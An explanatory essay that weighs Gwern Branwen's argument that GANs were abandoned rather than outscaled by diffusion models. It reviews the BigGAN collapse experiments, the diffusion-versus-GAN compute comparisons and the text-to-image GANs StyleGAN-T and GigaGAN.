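# Gwern's claim that GANs were abandoned before they were scaled

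## GANs, diffusion models and what BigGAN found in 2018

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new samples, usually images, resembling its training data. It has two neural networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image came from the training data or the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) still credited GANs with the best scores on most image-generation tasks. By the end of 2022 most researchers had turned to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps until an image remains.

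The usual explanation for the move from GANs to diffusion models is that diffusion models train more stably and gain more from extra size and computing power. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, rejected this explanation around 2022 in the essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*. He argued that nobody had shown GANs to scale worse, and that researchers dropped them because of historical accident and fashion. His main evidence is BigGAN, a family of GANs from 2018 whose instability, on his reading, went away with scale.

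### The adversarial objective

Goodfellow and colleagues set up training as a game over a single quantity V. The discriminator's updates push V up and the generator's updates push it down:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. E[log D(x)] is an average over real images, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when the discriminator gives every one of them a probability of 1. The generator makes an image, G(z), from a list of random numbers, z. E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] is an average over generated images, and it reaches its maximum when the discriminator gives all of them a probability of 0. Raising V means training the discriminator as an ordinary two-class classifier. Lowering V means changing the generator's weights so that D(G(z)) rises, which means the discriminator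 gives generated images a higher probability of being real.

The generator never receives a real image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how each pixel would have to change to raise the estimate D(G(z)). Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so the gradient almost vanishes. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which leaves the solution of the game unchanged and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

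They also proved that the game's solution is a generator whose images have the same distribution as real ones. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p is the probability density of real images and q that of generated ones. Substituting this discriminator into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At that point the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. But the proof that training reaches this solution assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that updates act on the probability distributions themselves. Real training satisfies neither assumption, because it alternates small steps on the weights of two finite networks. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that too many generator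 steps between discriminator updates could lead the generator to map many different values of z to the same image, which researchers now call "mode collapse". In a milder form, mode dropping, the generator omits some kinds of image in the data.

### Why training can go in circles

Most neural networks are trained to minimize one loss function. A GAN trains two networks, and each update to one changes the loss the other is minimizing. Ian Goodfellow explained in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that an update lowering one network's loss may raise the other's, and that the two can keep undoing each other's progress. He called the resulting failure to converge the largest problem facing GANs.

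*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduced the difficulty to a GAN with two parameters. All the real data sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator places all its samples at one point, θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. When θ is positive, training the discriminator raises ψ, and the generator moves down the slope towards 0. The slope is steepest just as the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator must then tilt the other way, and the generator overshoots again from the other side.

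Under infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate −ψ·c and ψ at the rate θ·c, where c is a common positive factor that depends on the choice of loss. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is −2θψc + 2θψc, which is zero, so the pair (θ, ψ) stays at a constant distance from the solution at (0, 0) and circles it forever. Mescheder and colleagues proved that when both networks take steps of finite size at the same time, the distance grows at every step, whatever the learning rate.

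They also found a remedy, which is to add a penalty to the discriminator's loss proportional to the squared gradient of its output at real images. Later papers call this the R1 penalty. In the toy model it acts like friction on ψ, so the parameters spiral into the solution instead of circling it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that more general GANs also converge locally with the penalty, even when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images, as natural images probably do. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) contains a proof that training with a newer GAN loss also circles without a gradient penalty and converges locally with one.

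These results show that instability comes from the game itself, not only from careless tuning. But they don't cover the effects of scale, because nothing in a two-parameter model corresponds to a larger network or dataset. The theory also doesn't predict how much the instability reduces image quality.

### How a diffusion model differs

A diffusion model has no opponent. To train one, a researcher takes a real image x₀, draws random Gaussian noise ε, and mixes them in proportions set by a time step t:

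xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step t, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and the actual noise ε, the version of the objective that *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) made standard. The researcher added the noise, so the right answer is known for every training example, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore classes the procedure as supervised regression. One noisy image doesn't contain enough information to recover the exact noise, so the best the network can do is predict the average noise over all the clean images that could have produced it, which points in the direction that removes corruption.

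Diffusion training is more stable than GAN training because its target doesn't change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) emphasizes that the noising process is fixed in advance and only the denoiser learns. Dhariwal and Nichol list a "stationary training objective" among the method's attractions. A diffusion run can still go wrong, for instance if the learning rate is too high, but it has no second network whose progress alters the task.

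The drawback of diffusion models is slower sampling. A GAN makes an image in one pass through the generator, while a diffusion model starts with noise and runs the image through its network many times, making it slightly cleaner each time. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 passes per image when they compared network designs.

### What FID and a scaling law measure

The fixed target also makes progress easier to measure. A diffusion model's loss on held-out images falls as the network gets better at its task, so researchers can use it to track progress. A GAN's loss depends on how good the opposing network is at the time, and a low loss may only mean that the opposing network is weak, so GAN researchers need an external metric.

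The standard one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. They ran the training images, and then 50,000 generated ones, through Inception-v3, an image classifier with fixed weights, and kept the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces for each image. For each set they computed the mean of those numbers and their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Writing m and C for the generated set and m′ and C′ for the real one,

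FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The difference of means picks up a generator whose images are off on average, and the covariance part picks up one whose images vary too little or in the wrong ways. A lower FID is better, and identical statistics give zero. Many papers also report the Inception Score, where higher is better. It rewards images that the classifier assigns confidently to one category while the whole set covers many categories. Dhariwal and Nichol point out that a model can do well on it by memorizing a small part of the dataset.

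FID has its own defects. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) studied a case in which giving the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps improved ImageReward, an automatic score for individual images, but worsened FID against COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. About two thirds of the increase in FID lay along one of the 2,048 feature directions, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object. The model's images were drifting towards simple compositions, which raised FID. FID also depends on the reference images and on the network that supplies the features, so FIDs computed with different classifiers are on different scales.

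A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of training runs in order to predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. The common form is

error = floor + a × (scale)^(−b)

where the floor is the error that no amount of scale removes and the exponent b sets how fast the rest shrinks. With b = 0.1, ten times the scale removes about a fifth of the reducible error; with b = 0.2, more than a third. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the idea famous by showing that the loss of language models follows such power laws, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds two qualifications: the law for one quantity holds only while the others are not bottlenecks, and the exponents are not necessarily universal.

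The claim that one family of models scales worse than another is a claim about two such curves. A comparison at one size can't settle it, because the family that is ahead at small scale may have the smaller exponent and fall behind later. A training collapse limits how long a run can continue, but it doesn't measure the exponent.

### BigGAN on ImageNet

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, set out to learn what happens when a GAN grows. They released the paper in 2018, having done the work at DeepMind, and called the models BigGANs. Their main dataset was ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and their starting point was an earlier network, SA-GAN, with a batch size of 256. (The batch size is the number of images that go into each training step.) They raised the batch size first and then widened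 the layers of both networks by half, which roughly doubled the number of parameters. These are their results at a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels:

| Batch size | Base channels (width) | Parameters | FID | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (SA-GAN) | 64 | 81.5 million | 18.65 | none in 1,000,000 steps |
| 512 | 64 | 81.5 million | 15.30 | none in 1,000,000 steps |
| 1,024 | 64 | 81.5 million | 14.88 | none in 1,000,000 steps |
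| 2,048 | 64 | 81.5 million | 12.39 | at 732,000 steps |
| 2,048 | 96 | 173.5 million | 9.54 | at about 295,000 steps |

The gains are large, and they also appear in the Inception Score, which rises from 52.5 in the top row to 93.0 in the bottom row. Brock and colleagues conjectured that a bigger batch covers more of the variety in the data and so gives both networks better gradients. But training eventually collapsed in the two best settings, with image quality falling from its peak to its lowest point within a few hundred steps. The FIDs in those rows come from copies of the network saved just before the collapse.

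The table is weaker evidence that large batches cause collapse than that wide networks do. A run with a batch of 2,048 processes twice as many images per step as one with 1,024, and it had processed 1.5 billion when it collapsed at step 732,000. The run with 1,024 was still stable when it stopped at a million steps, but it had processed only about 1 billion images and might also have collapsed if it had continued. This doesn't explain the result for width, because the wider network collapsed after only about 600 million images. The wider network also collapsed sooner in a second comparison, which used all of Brock and colleagues' architectural refinements and a batch of 2,048. The network with 96 base channels collapsed at about 165,000 steps, and the one with 64 at about 371,000.

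They then tried to prevent the collapse. In some layers of the generator, the largest singular value, which measures how strongly a layer can amplify its input, grew throughout training and exploded at the end. Penalizing or clamping that value stopped the explosion but not the collapse, so the explosion looks more like a symptom than a cause. The R1 penalty on the discriminator, at the strength Mescheder and colleagues had recommended, made training stable but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. At a tenth of that strength, the weakest setting that still prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also stabilized training but lowered the score when applied to the discriminator, as did two other regularizers. Brock and colleagues concluded that they got better models by letting collapse happen late in training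 and keeping a copy from before it.

Some of the most informative BigGAN experiments began from copies of the model saved shortly before a collapse. The discriminator remained stable when it kept training against a frozen generator. When the discriminator was frozen instead, the generator broke down at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. Lowering the generator's learning rate could delay collapse by more than 100,000 steps, but the images stopped improving. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate caused immediate collapse. The discriminator evidently has to keep up with the generator, although giving it extra steps or a higher learning rate was not enough to make training stable. The BigGAN paper attributes the instability to the interaction of the two networks, which is much what the toy model would suggest.

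They also looked for memorization. Discriminators that had not yet collapsed classified more than 98% of the ImageNet training images correctly, but only 50 to 55% of the validation images, which is about chance. The networks had in effect memorized the training set rather than learned a general difference between real and generated images. Brock and colleagues suggested how this could lead to instability. Once the discriminator classifies every real image confidently and correctly, real images stop contributing any gradient, and only generated images still affect its outputs, always pushing them down. Eventually it misjudges many real images at once and receives a large, abrupt correction.

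This is plausible, but two findings count against it. None of the regularizers improved the discriminator's validation accuracy, even those strong enough to prevent collapse, so a discriminator can memorize its data without the run failing. And the obvious remedies for memorization, a smaller discriminator or dropout, made the models worse.

### BigGAN on JFT-300M

If memorization contributes to collapse, a dataset too large to memorize should help. Brock and colleagues had such a dataset in JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. They kept the 8,500 most common labels, which left 292 million images, more than 200 times as many as in ImageNet. They trained at 256 × 256 pixels with a batch size of 2,048. As the full BigGAN design grew from 99 million to 208 million to 356 million parameters, FID fell from 23.48 to 18.84 to 13.75. The largest network had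 128 base channels, a width that had not helped on ImageNet.

The JFT-300M FIDs, such as 13.75, can't be compared with the ImageNet ones, such as 9.54, because Brock and colleagues computed them with a different classifier, which they had trained on JFT-300M itself. The trend within the JFT-300M series is clear enough, but three points don't establish a scaling law. The usual formula has three unknowns, so it can normally fit three points whether or not the law is true.

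The paper's most important observation for the later argument, made in two sentences, is that the models stayed stable on JFT-300M for many hundreds of thousands of steps without the heavy regularization that ImageNet had required. Brock and colleagues inferred that moving to larger datasets "may partially alleviate GAN stability issues". Their caution is warranted, because the JFT-300M runs differed from the ImageNet ablations in resolution, number of categories and variety of pictures as well as in number of images, and the paper has no runs on datasets of intermediate size that would separate these influences.

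The number of passes over the data also differed, and this may be the most telling difference. A commenter in the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize* estimated that the JFT-300M runs went through their dataset four or five times at most, which makes it unlikely that the discriminator memorized individual images. By the same calculation, the wide ImageNet model in the table had gone through its data some 470 times when it collapsed. The JFT-300M runs might therefore have been stable because the discriminator saw each image too few times to memorize it, in which case a much longer run on the same images could still fail.

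"Scaling" thus covers two different changes in the BigGAN experiments. Enlarging the network while keeping to ImageNet's 1.3 million images made training collapse sooner, and a larger batch may have done the same. Anyone who cites BigGAN to show that big GANs are unstable is relying on these runs. Training on JFT-300M, which has hundreds of times more images, seemed to relieve the problem, even for networks larger than any in the table, and citations of BigGAN to show that scale cures instability rely on this result. Neither set of runs includes a diffusion model for comparison.

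## How diffusion replaced GANs by 2022, and Gwern's explanation

Dhariwal and Nichol, both at OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that they wanted an alternative to GANs because two drawbacks make them "difficult to scale and apply to new domains". They said GANs capture less of the variety in their training data than models trained to estimate probabilities, and often collapse unless the researcher carefully chooses the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and regularizers. They cited three earlier papers on the collapses, including the BigGAN paper, but ran no experiment on how GANs scale.

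At that point, diffusion models still trailed BigGAN-deep on ImageNet. Dhariwal and Nichol suspected this was because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because GANs let users trade variety for more convincing images. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages.

They tested architectural changes one at a time on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. The most helpful single change was using BigGAN's residual blocks wherever the network shrinks or enlarges its internal representation of the image, which lowered FID by 1.2 after 700,000 steps. Together, the changes they kept lowered FID from 15.33 to 12.19.

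BigGAN's way of trading variety for quality is to draw the random input z only from near the centre of its distribution. Diffusion models had no equivalent, so Dhariwal and Nichol developed one from earlier work and called it classifier guidance. They trained a classifier on noisy images. At each denoising step, the classifier's gradient indicates how to change the noisy image xₜ so that the desired label y becomes more probable, and the sampler shifts the mean of its next draw in that direction:

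shifted mean = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance the diffusion model would use without guidance, and s sets the guidance strength. Raising s roughly amounts to replacing p(y | x) with p(y | x)^s, which favours images that the classifier assigns to the label with high confidence.

Guidance had a large effect. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the diffusion model had an FID of 10.94 without guidance and 4.59 with it, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep. At 512 × 512, the figures were 23.24, 7.72 and 8.43. At both resolutions, a single diffusion model did worse than the GAN without guidance, its substitute for the GAN's own technique, and better with it. On LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by scene and object, Dhariwal and Nichol trained a separate model for each of three categories, and these models beat the best GANs even without guidance.

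### The compute comparison

In an appendix, Dhariwal and Nichol compared training costs, in days of work for one Nvidia V100 processor. The GAN for LSUN is StyleGAN2, a design best known for its realistic faces. These are their cheapest diffusion runs that beat the GAN on each dataset:

| Dataset and resolution | GAN | GAN compute (V100-days) | GAN FID | Diffusion compute (V100-days) | Diffusion FID |
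|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN Horse, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 | 116 | 2.95 |
| LSUN Cat, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 | 63 | 5.67 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 | 126 | 4.93 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 | 198 | 7.59 |

On LSUN Horse, adding dropout lowered the diffusion model's FID further, to 2.57, for the same compute.

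The LSUN rows are more reliable than the ImageNet rows because StyleGAN2's developers had published its training speed. For BigGAN-deep, Dhariwal and Nichol had only rough training times on Google's TPU chips, which they converted at two TPU-days to one V100-day. The last two ImageNet rows also depend on a two-stage design, in which a guided model makes a small image and a second diffusion model enlarges it. A single guided model at 256 × 256 needed 393 V100-days to reach an FID of 6.49, well above the estimate for BigGAN-deep. The table covers only training, so it leaves out the 1,000 passes that the LSUN diffusion models ran to generate each image.

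Even so, these numbers gave anyone choosing a method in 2021 good reason to prefer diffusion, though they don't show that diffusion scales better. Dhariwal and Nichol trained the 128 × 128 diffusion model for up to 530 V100-days, which lowered its FID to 3.09, but nobody trained BigGAN-deep with eight times its original compute.

### The advantages Gwern claims for GANs

Gwern begins *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* from the puzzle that no larger GAN followed BigGAN, although researchers trained other kinds of model on billions of images. He then lists what GANs still do better. They generate in one pass and need little memory. Their random input z works as a set of controls, so a user can edit an image by moving z, and sampling involves no choice of solver, noise schedule or guidance strength. They also favour precision over recall, which he considers the better bias for most applications.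 (Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generator can approximate.)

The claim about speed was right in 2022, although the gap was narrowing. With 25 passes instead of 250, Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model still had an FID of 5.44 on ImageNet at 256 × 256, better than BigGAN-deep's.

The claim about precision holds only for some GANs. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, BigGAN-deep had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, while the guided diffusion model had 0.82 and 0.52. But on LSUN Horse, StyleGAN2 scored lower than diffusion on both measures, with 0.63 and 0.48 against 0.69 and 0.55. Diffusion users can also get BigGAN-deep's high precision and low recall, since raising the guidance strength to 10 gave a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.32.

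The essay lists better quality "at present" and the ability to follow text among diffusion's advantages. Gwern considers the second an accident of timing, because most GANs were developed before text conditioning became routine with CLIP, a model that relates images to captions. He sees no reason why a GAN couldn't be conditioned on text too.

### Unproven, or false?

Gwern quotes a researcher, Grigorii Sotnikov, who was convinced that diffusion and autoregressive models "just scale better" with compute. (An autoregressive model generates an image piece by piece, each conditioned on the ones before.) Gwern replies that this "may be true, but there is little evidence for it". He knew of one modest scaling law for diffusion, fitted to an early model worse than BigGAN, and some for autoregressive models on images of 32 × 32 pixels, but there was none for GANs.

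The essay's subtitle is much bolder, calling the idea that diffusion models won because they "scale better and stabler" "unproven, and false". Gwern offers evidence against the claim that they are more stable. Against the claim that they scale better, he offers only the lack of evidence for it. Without a scaling law for GANs, nobody could say in 2022 whether they scaled worse than diffusion models or equally well, so only "unproven" is defensible on that point. He also dismisses existing compute comparisons as few and poor without discussing the Dhariwal and Nichol table, although he quotes their introduction. The table doesn't settle the matter, but it is harder to dismiss than the scaling law he mentions.

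### Evidence on stability

Gwern complains that the literature on GAN instability is old and small. He notes that one popular citation is a figure from *Are GANs Created Equal* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared seven GAN losses on a single architecture, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each loss on each dataset. Training was extremely sensitive to the settings, and no loss was significantly more stable than the rest. Even with the best settings, retraining 50 times from different random starting weights produced severe mode collapses or failed runs for some combinations of loss and dataset.

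But the datasets were handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten categories) and celebrity faces, and the batch size was 64. Lucic and colleagues cautioned that more complex data might need many more parameters, and that the differences between methods might then grow. So Gwern is right that their figure can't establish that GANs fail on hundreds of millions of images. It does show that researchers of the period had to search repeatedly for settings that worked.

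Gwern's main counter-evidence is that BigGAN trained stably on JFT-300M. If GANs were fundamentally unstable, he argues, making the data about 300 times larger and more varied should have made training fail almost immediately. He concludes that GAN instability is only a result of training models that are too small on datasets that are too small. The BigGAN experiments support only the part about datasets, since widening the network on ImageNet made training collapse sooner.

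The other evidence comes from Tensorfork, an informal group, including Gwern and the programmer Shawn Presser, that trained models on computing time donated by Google. In 2020 they pooled ImageNet, face photographs, anime illustrations and YFCC100M, a large set of photographs from Flickr, into about 110 million images. Gwern says the conventional wisdom was that such a mixture would make training unstable and that each dataset needed its own model. The group trained StyleGAN2 and BigGAN on everything at once, without labels, and called these "chaos runs". Both models trained stably. StyleGAN2 produced mostly blobs, which Gwern blames on the heavy regularization that makes it so good at faces, but BigGAN improved steadily.

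The chaos runs are weak evidence. The essay gives no FID, model size or training length for them. Training length matters because the ImageNet BigGANs in the main series collapsed only after 600 million to 1.5 billion images, and a chaos run would have needed five to fourteen passes through its data to process as many. Gwern grants that the BigGAN run was far from convergence, and it also had a bug. The public code the group used initialized gamma, a multiplier in the network's normalization layers, to 0 instead of the original model's 1, so the layers began by multiplying their signals by nearly zero. Presser found the error in 2021, after the group had disbanded. A model that is learning badly may never reach the stage at which good GANs collapse.

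Another set of Tensorfork runs was less stable. In *Making Anime With BigGAN*, Gwern describes BigGANs that the group trained at 256 × 256 pixels on a dataset that grew to more than 3 million anime images and illustrations. Adding new datasets partway through "destabilized the models greatly". A "flood loss" seems to have stabilized them by halting the training of either network when it got too far ahead, but some variants with an extra self-supervised loss never recovered.

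These runs don't isolate the effect of dataset size on stability, because other things changed too. Suddenly adding more data caused instability. But the best run lasted 607,250 steps, while the ImageNet model with the same batch size (2,048) and width (96 base channels) collapsed at about 295,000. The flood loss, the different learning rates, or both may explain the difference. The group later found that the software's random cropping of images had also been destabilizing its models.

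Gwern also looked for counterexamples. He asked on Reddit and Twitter, and asked various researchers directly, whether they knew of other GAN runs on this scale, published or not, and especially of any that had diverged. He received no examples of either failed or successful runs. This is some evidence against a hidden record of failures, but it mostly suggests that hardly anyone had tried training GANs at this scale.

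Gwern's central argument from this evidence is that GANs seem unlikely to be highly unstable at about 1 million images, highly stable at about 100 million, and then hopelessly unstable again at 1 billion and beyond. This is a reasonable argument about dataset size, even though it rests on so few runs. But researchers who move to a billion images also enlarge the network, train for longer and replace category labels with sentences, and any of these changes might affect stability. Stability also doesn't guarantee quality, as StyleGAN2's blobs illustrate.

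### Why researchers left

The historical part of Gwern's explanation is about individuals. Andrew Brock, BigGAN's first author, told him that he stopped because his interests had moved to more basic questions of architecture, particularly a family of image classifiers called NFNets, and not because of any problem with BigGAN. DeepMind released BigGAN's generators but withheld the discriminators, which Gwern says it did to prevent further training, so outsiders had to start from scratch. Tensorfork did so and ran into the gamma bug. The next people with the resources to scale image models specialized in other methods. Gwern thinks that by the time diffusion was succeeding, researchers were repeating in their papers, without evidence, that GANs can't be trained at scale.

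The dates support Gwern on one point. BigGAN appeared in 2018 and diffusion models didn't overtake it on ImageNet until 2021, so diffusion's success can't explain why nobody trained a larger BigGAN in 2019 or 2020. But instability could explain it, even if it didn't make larger GANs impossible to train. In 2019 Gwern spent about $1,400 training a BigGAN on anime portraits, and it began to collapse after some 80,000 steps. He concluded in *Making Anime With BigGAN* that on large or hard datasets "mode collapse is too risky" given the investment required. He suspected that software bugs, which kept his batches small, had caused the collapse. Even so, the fear of losing an expensive run would give researchers a practical reason to abandon GANs, rather than fashion.

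Tom Goldstein, a machine-learning researcher whom Gwern quotes in the essay, thought GANs had a more fundamental problem. Training one means finding a saddle point, where neither network can lower its loss, and this is an unstable kind of problem. Goldstein said tricks help but don't remove the difficulty. It took three years to get from the first GAN to stable training on ImageNet, and he expected training a GAN on the much larger dataset behind OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL·E to be "extremely challenging". Gwern replies that DALL·E was also painful to train, because of problems with low-precision arithmetic.

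The mathematics supports Goldstein's explanation of why GANs are harder to train. Ochs, in *Why Adversarial Diffusion Trains More Stably Than GANs*, extended Mescheder and colleagues' analysis of circling to diffusion and showed that diffusion's squared-error loss causes no circling near the solution. In a hybrid that denoises in steps but also has a discriminator, the circling is weaker because it averages out over the steps. But this is a local analysis with small two-dimensional experiments. It doesn't answer Gwern's question about scale, and Goldstein has not shown that the difficulty grows with the data.

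Ian Goodfellow also blames the second network for GANs' decline. In Le Random's interview *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), he recalled that his fellow students had at first objected that training one network is hard enough without training another inside the loop. He called the objection fair and "a lot of why GANs are not the state of the art" now. He said methods without this extra complexity replaced GANs, though adversarial training survives as one component of many image generators.

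Goodfellow's explanation is compatible with most of Gwern's evidence. GANs might have been able to scale without limit and still have lost to a method that gives researchers less trouble. But his explanation conflicts with the word "accident". If researchers moved to diffusion because it was simpler, they would probably have done so whatever Brock had chosen to work on.

### Fashion, compute and the prediction

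The essay reflects a more general view that Gwern defended in an online discussion in late 2022. He argued that compute, data and parameters matter far more than architecture, and that nearly every type of image model works once scaled. When researchers compared GAN architectures fairly, with equal tuning, most of the supposed progress disappeared. Lucic and colleagues found something close to this. With enough tuning, nearly all their GANs reached similar FIDs. But they varied the loss and kept the architecture fixed, so their result can't show that architecture is unimportant.

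Another participant in the discussion objected that controlling for compute can't reveal how much cleverness contributed, since a curve may keep rising only because researchers keep finding better designs and settings as they scale. The history of diffusion partly supports this objection. Dhariwal and Nichol overtook GANs with redesigned networks and guidance as well as more compute.

Other fields offer precedents for both sides. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Samuel Smith, Brock and colleagues, showed that an older method had been underrated. They trained NFNets, the convolutional networks for which Brock had left GANs, on some 4 billion labelled images, and these matched the more fashionable vision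 transformers at similar compute. On the other side, Yi Tay and colleagues scaled ten language architectures in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) and found that the ranking changed with size, so a model that does well when small may fall behind later. The fact that nobody had seen GANs fail is therefore not enough reason to assume they would have kept pace. The convolutional networks are also an imperfect parallel for GANs, since they and the transformers learned the same classification task, whereas GANs and diffusion models have different training objectives.

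In the same discussion, Gwern predicted that GANs would also work well, and would generate images much faster, if anyone made a real effort to improve them and run them at the scale of their rivals. He made an exception for StyleGAN, which he wrote scales notoriously badly to complex data and would never work well on billions of varied images. His prediction is more modest than the essay's subtitle, because a GAN could work well at scale and still scale worse than a diffusion model. The first large test of the prediction was GigaGAN, a text-to-image GAN released in March 2023.

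## Large text-to-image GANs, 2023–2024

Two months before GigaGAN, a group from the University of Tübingen and Nvidia, including the developers of the original StyleGAN, released a text-to-image GAN called StyleGAN-T (Sauer, Karras and colleagues, 2023). The group wanted to make GANs competitive again at a task where diffusion and autoregressive models performed far better.

StyleGAN-T builds on StyleGAN-XL, a 2022 version of StyleGAN for ImageNet, and replaces its category labels with CLIP encodings of captions. Making the generator much deeper caused mode collapse early in training. To prevent this, half the convolution layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, and each correction is initially multiplied by 0.00001 so that the layers fade in gradually. The new discriminator processes images with a frozen, pretrained network, and only five small networks on top of it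 are trained. Another loss pushes the generator towards images whose CLIP encoding matches the caption's. In small test runs, the generator changes lowered FID from 51.88 to 45.10, the new discriminator then lowered it to 26.77, and the CLIP loss lowered it to 20.52.

Sauer and colleagues saw no instability as they enlarged the redesigned model, whose final generator had about 1 billion parameters. Training took four weeks on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs, about a quarter of the compute used for Stable Diffusion. The model trained on about 560 million images, slightly more than two passes through a dataset of 250 million. Because the images were repeated so little, as with BigGAN on JFT-300M, the run does not show whether a much longer one would have stayed stable.

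On COCO at 64 × 64 pixels, StyleGAN-T had an FID of 7.30, slightly better than the best diffusion model in the comparison (7.40). At 256 × 256 its FID was 13.90, worse than Stable Diffusion's 8.59. Sauer and colleagues blamed the layers that enlarge the image, which had received only about a tenth of the compute, and left open whether more capacity or longer training would close the gap. The model was also poor at attaching attributes to the right objects and drawing legible text.

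### What happened when StyleGAN2 grew

Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, asked whether GANs had reached a plateau or could still grow and benefit from web-scale data. To find out, they built GigaGAN and trained it on captioned images from two very large web collections, LAION2B-en and COYO-700M, after filtering out small, watermarked, unattractive or badly captioned pictures.

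The researchers first tried the simplest approach, giving StyleGAN2 a text input and making it 5.7 times larger. FID got worse, and they reported that enlarging the network this way quickly made training unstable. They then returned to a small network and added their fixes one at a time. The CLIP score in the last column measures how well the images match their prompts, and higher is better.

| Model | Parameters | FID | CLIP score |
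|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with text input | 27.8 million | 29.91 | 0.222 |
| The same, 5.7 times larger | 158.9 million | 34.07 | 0.223 |
| Small network, tuned | 26.2 million | 28.11 | 0.228 |
| + attention | 59.0 million | 23.87 | 0.235 |
| + wrong captions with real images | 59.0 million | 27.29 | 0.250 |
| + wrong captions with generated images too | 59.0 million | 21.66 | 0.254 |
| + filters that depend on the prompt | 80.2 million | 19.97 | 0.261 |
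| + more layers | 161.9 million | 19.18 | 0.263 |
| + CLIP loss | 161.9 million | 14.88 | 0.280 |
| + training at several image scales | 164.0 million | 14.92 | 0.300 |
| + second discriminator using CLIP | 164.0 million | 13.67 | 0.287 |
| Larger network, longer training | 652.5 million | 9.18 | 0.307 |

All these models generate images of 64 × 64 pixels. Every run except the last had 100,000 steps with a batch size of 256.

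### How the remedies work

**Filters that depend on the prompt.** A convolution layer slides small filters across the image. In StyleGAN2 the same filters have to serve every prompt, whether it asks for a face or a landscape. Widening the layer would add filters, but the network would have to apply each of them at every position. GigaGAN instead stores a bank of N filters, K₁ to K_N, and blends them into one filter for each image:

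K = a₁K₁ + … + a_N K_N, where (a₁, …, a_N) = softmax(Wᵀw + b)

Here w is a "style vector" that the generator computes from the prompt and the random input z, and W and b are learned. The softmax function ensures that the weights a₁ to a_N are positive and add up to 1. The blending happens once per layer, not at every position, so a larger bank adds capacity with little extra computation.

GigaGAN adds attention layers to StyleGAN, whose convolutions combine only neighbouring parts of an image. Attention lets each position draw on distant parts of the image and on individual words of the prompt, but simply adding it to StyleGAN often made training collapse. Kang and colleagues suspected the standard attention formula, which scores each pair of positions by the dot product of two vectors. This formula puts no limit on how strongly a layer's output can react to a small change in its input, and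 earlier work had found that limiting this sensitivity in the discriminator is important for stability. GigaGAN therefore scores pairs by the distance between the vectors. It also starts with weaker attention layers and penalizes large weights in them.

**Training at several scales.** The generator builds an image from coarse to fine. Kang and colleagues noticed that its early, low-resolution layers became nearly inactive whatever the prompt, although these layers should determine the overall structure. To give these layers their own training signal, they had the generator output five versions of each image, from 4 to 64 pixels wide. The discriminator assesses each version separately and at several stages of its processing, which gives 15 predictions per image. An earlier method assessed all the versions together, but at this scale it made training less stable because it kept the generator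 from adjusting its first low-resolution output. Training at several scales left FID almost unchanged and raised the CLIP score from 0.280 to 0.300.

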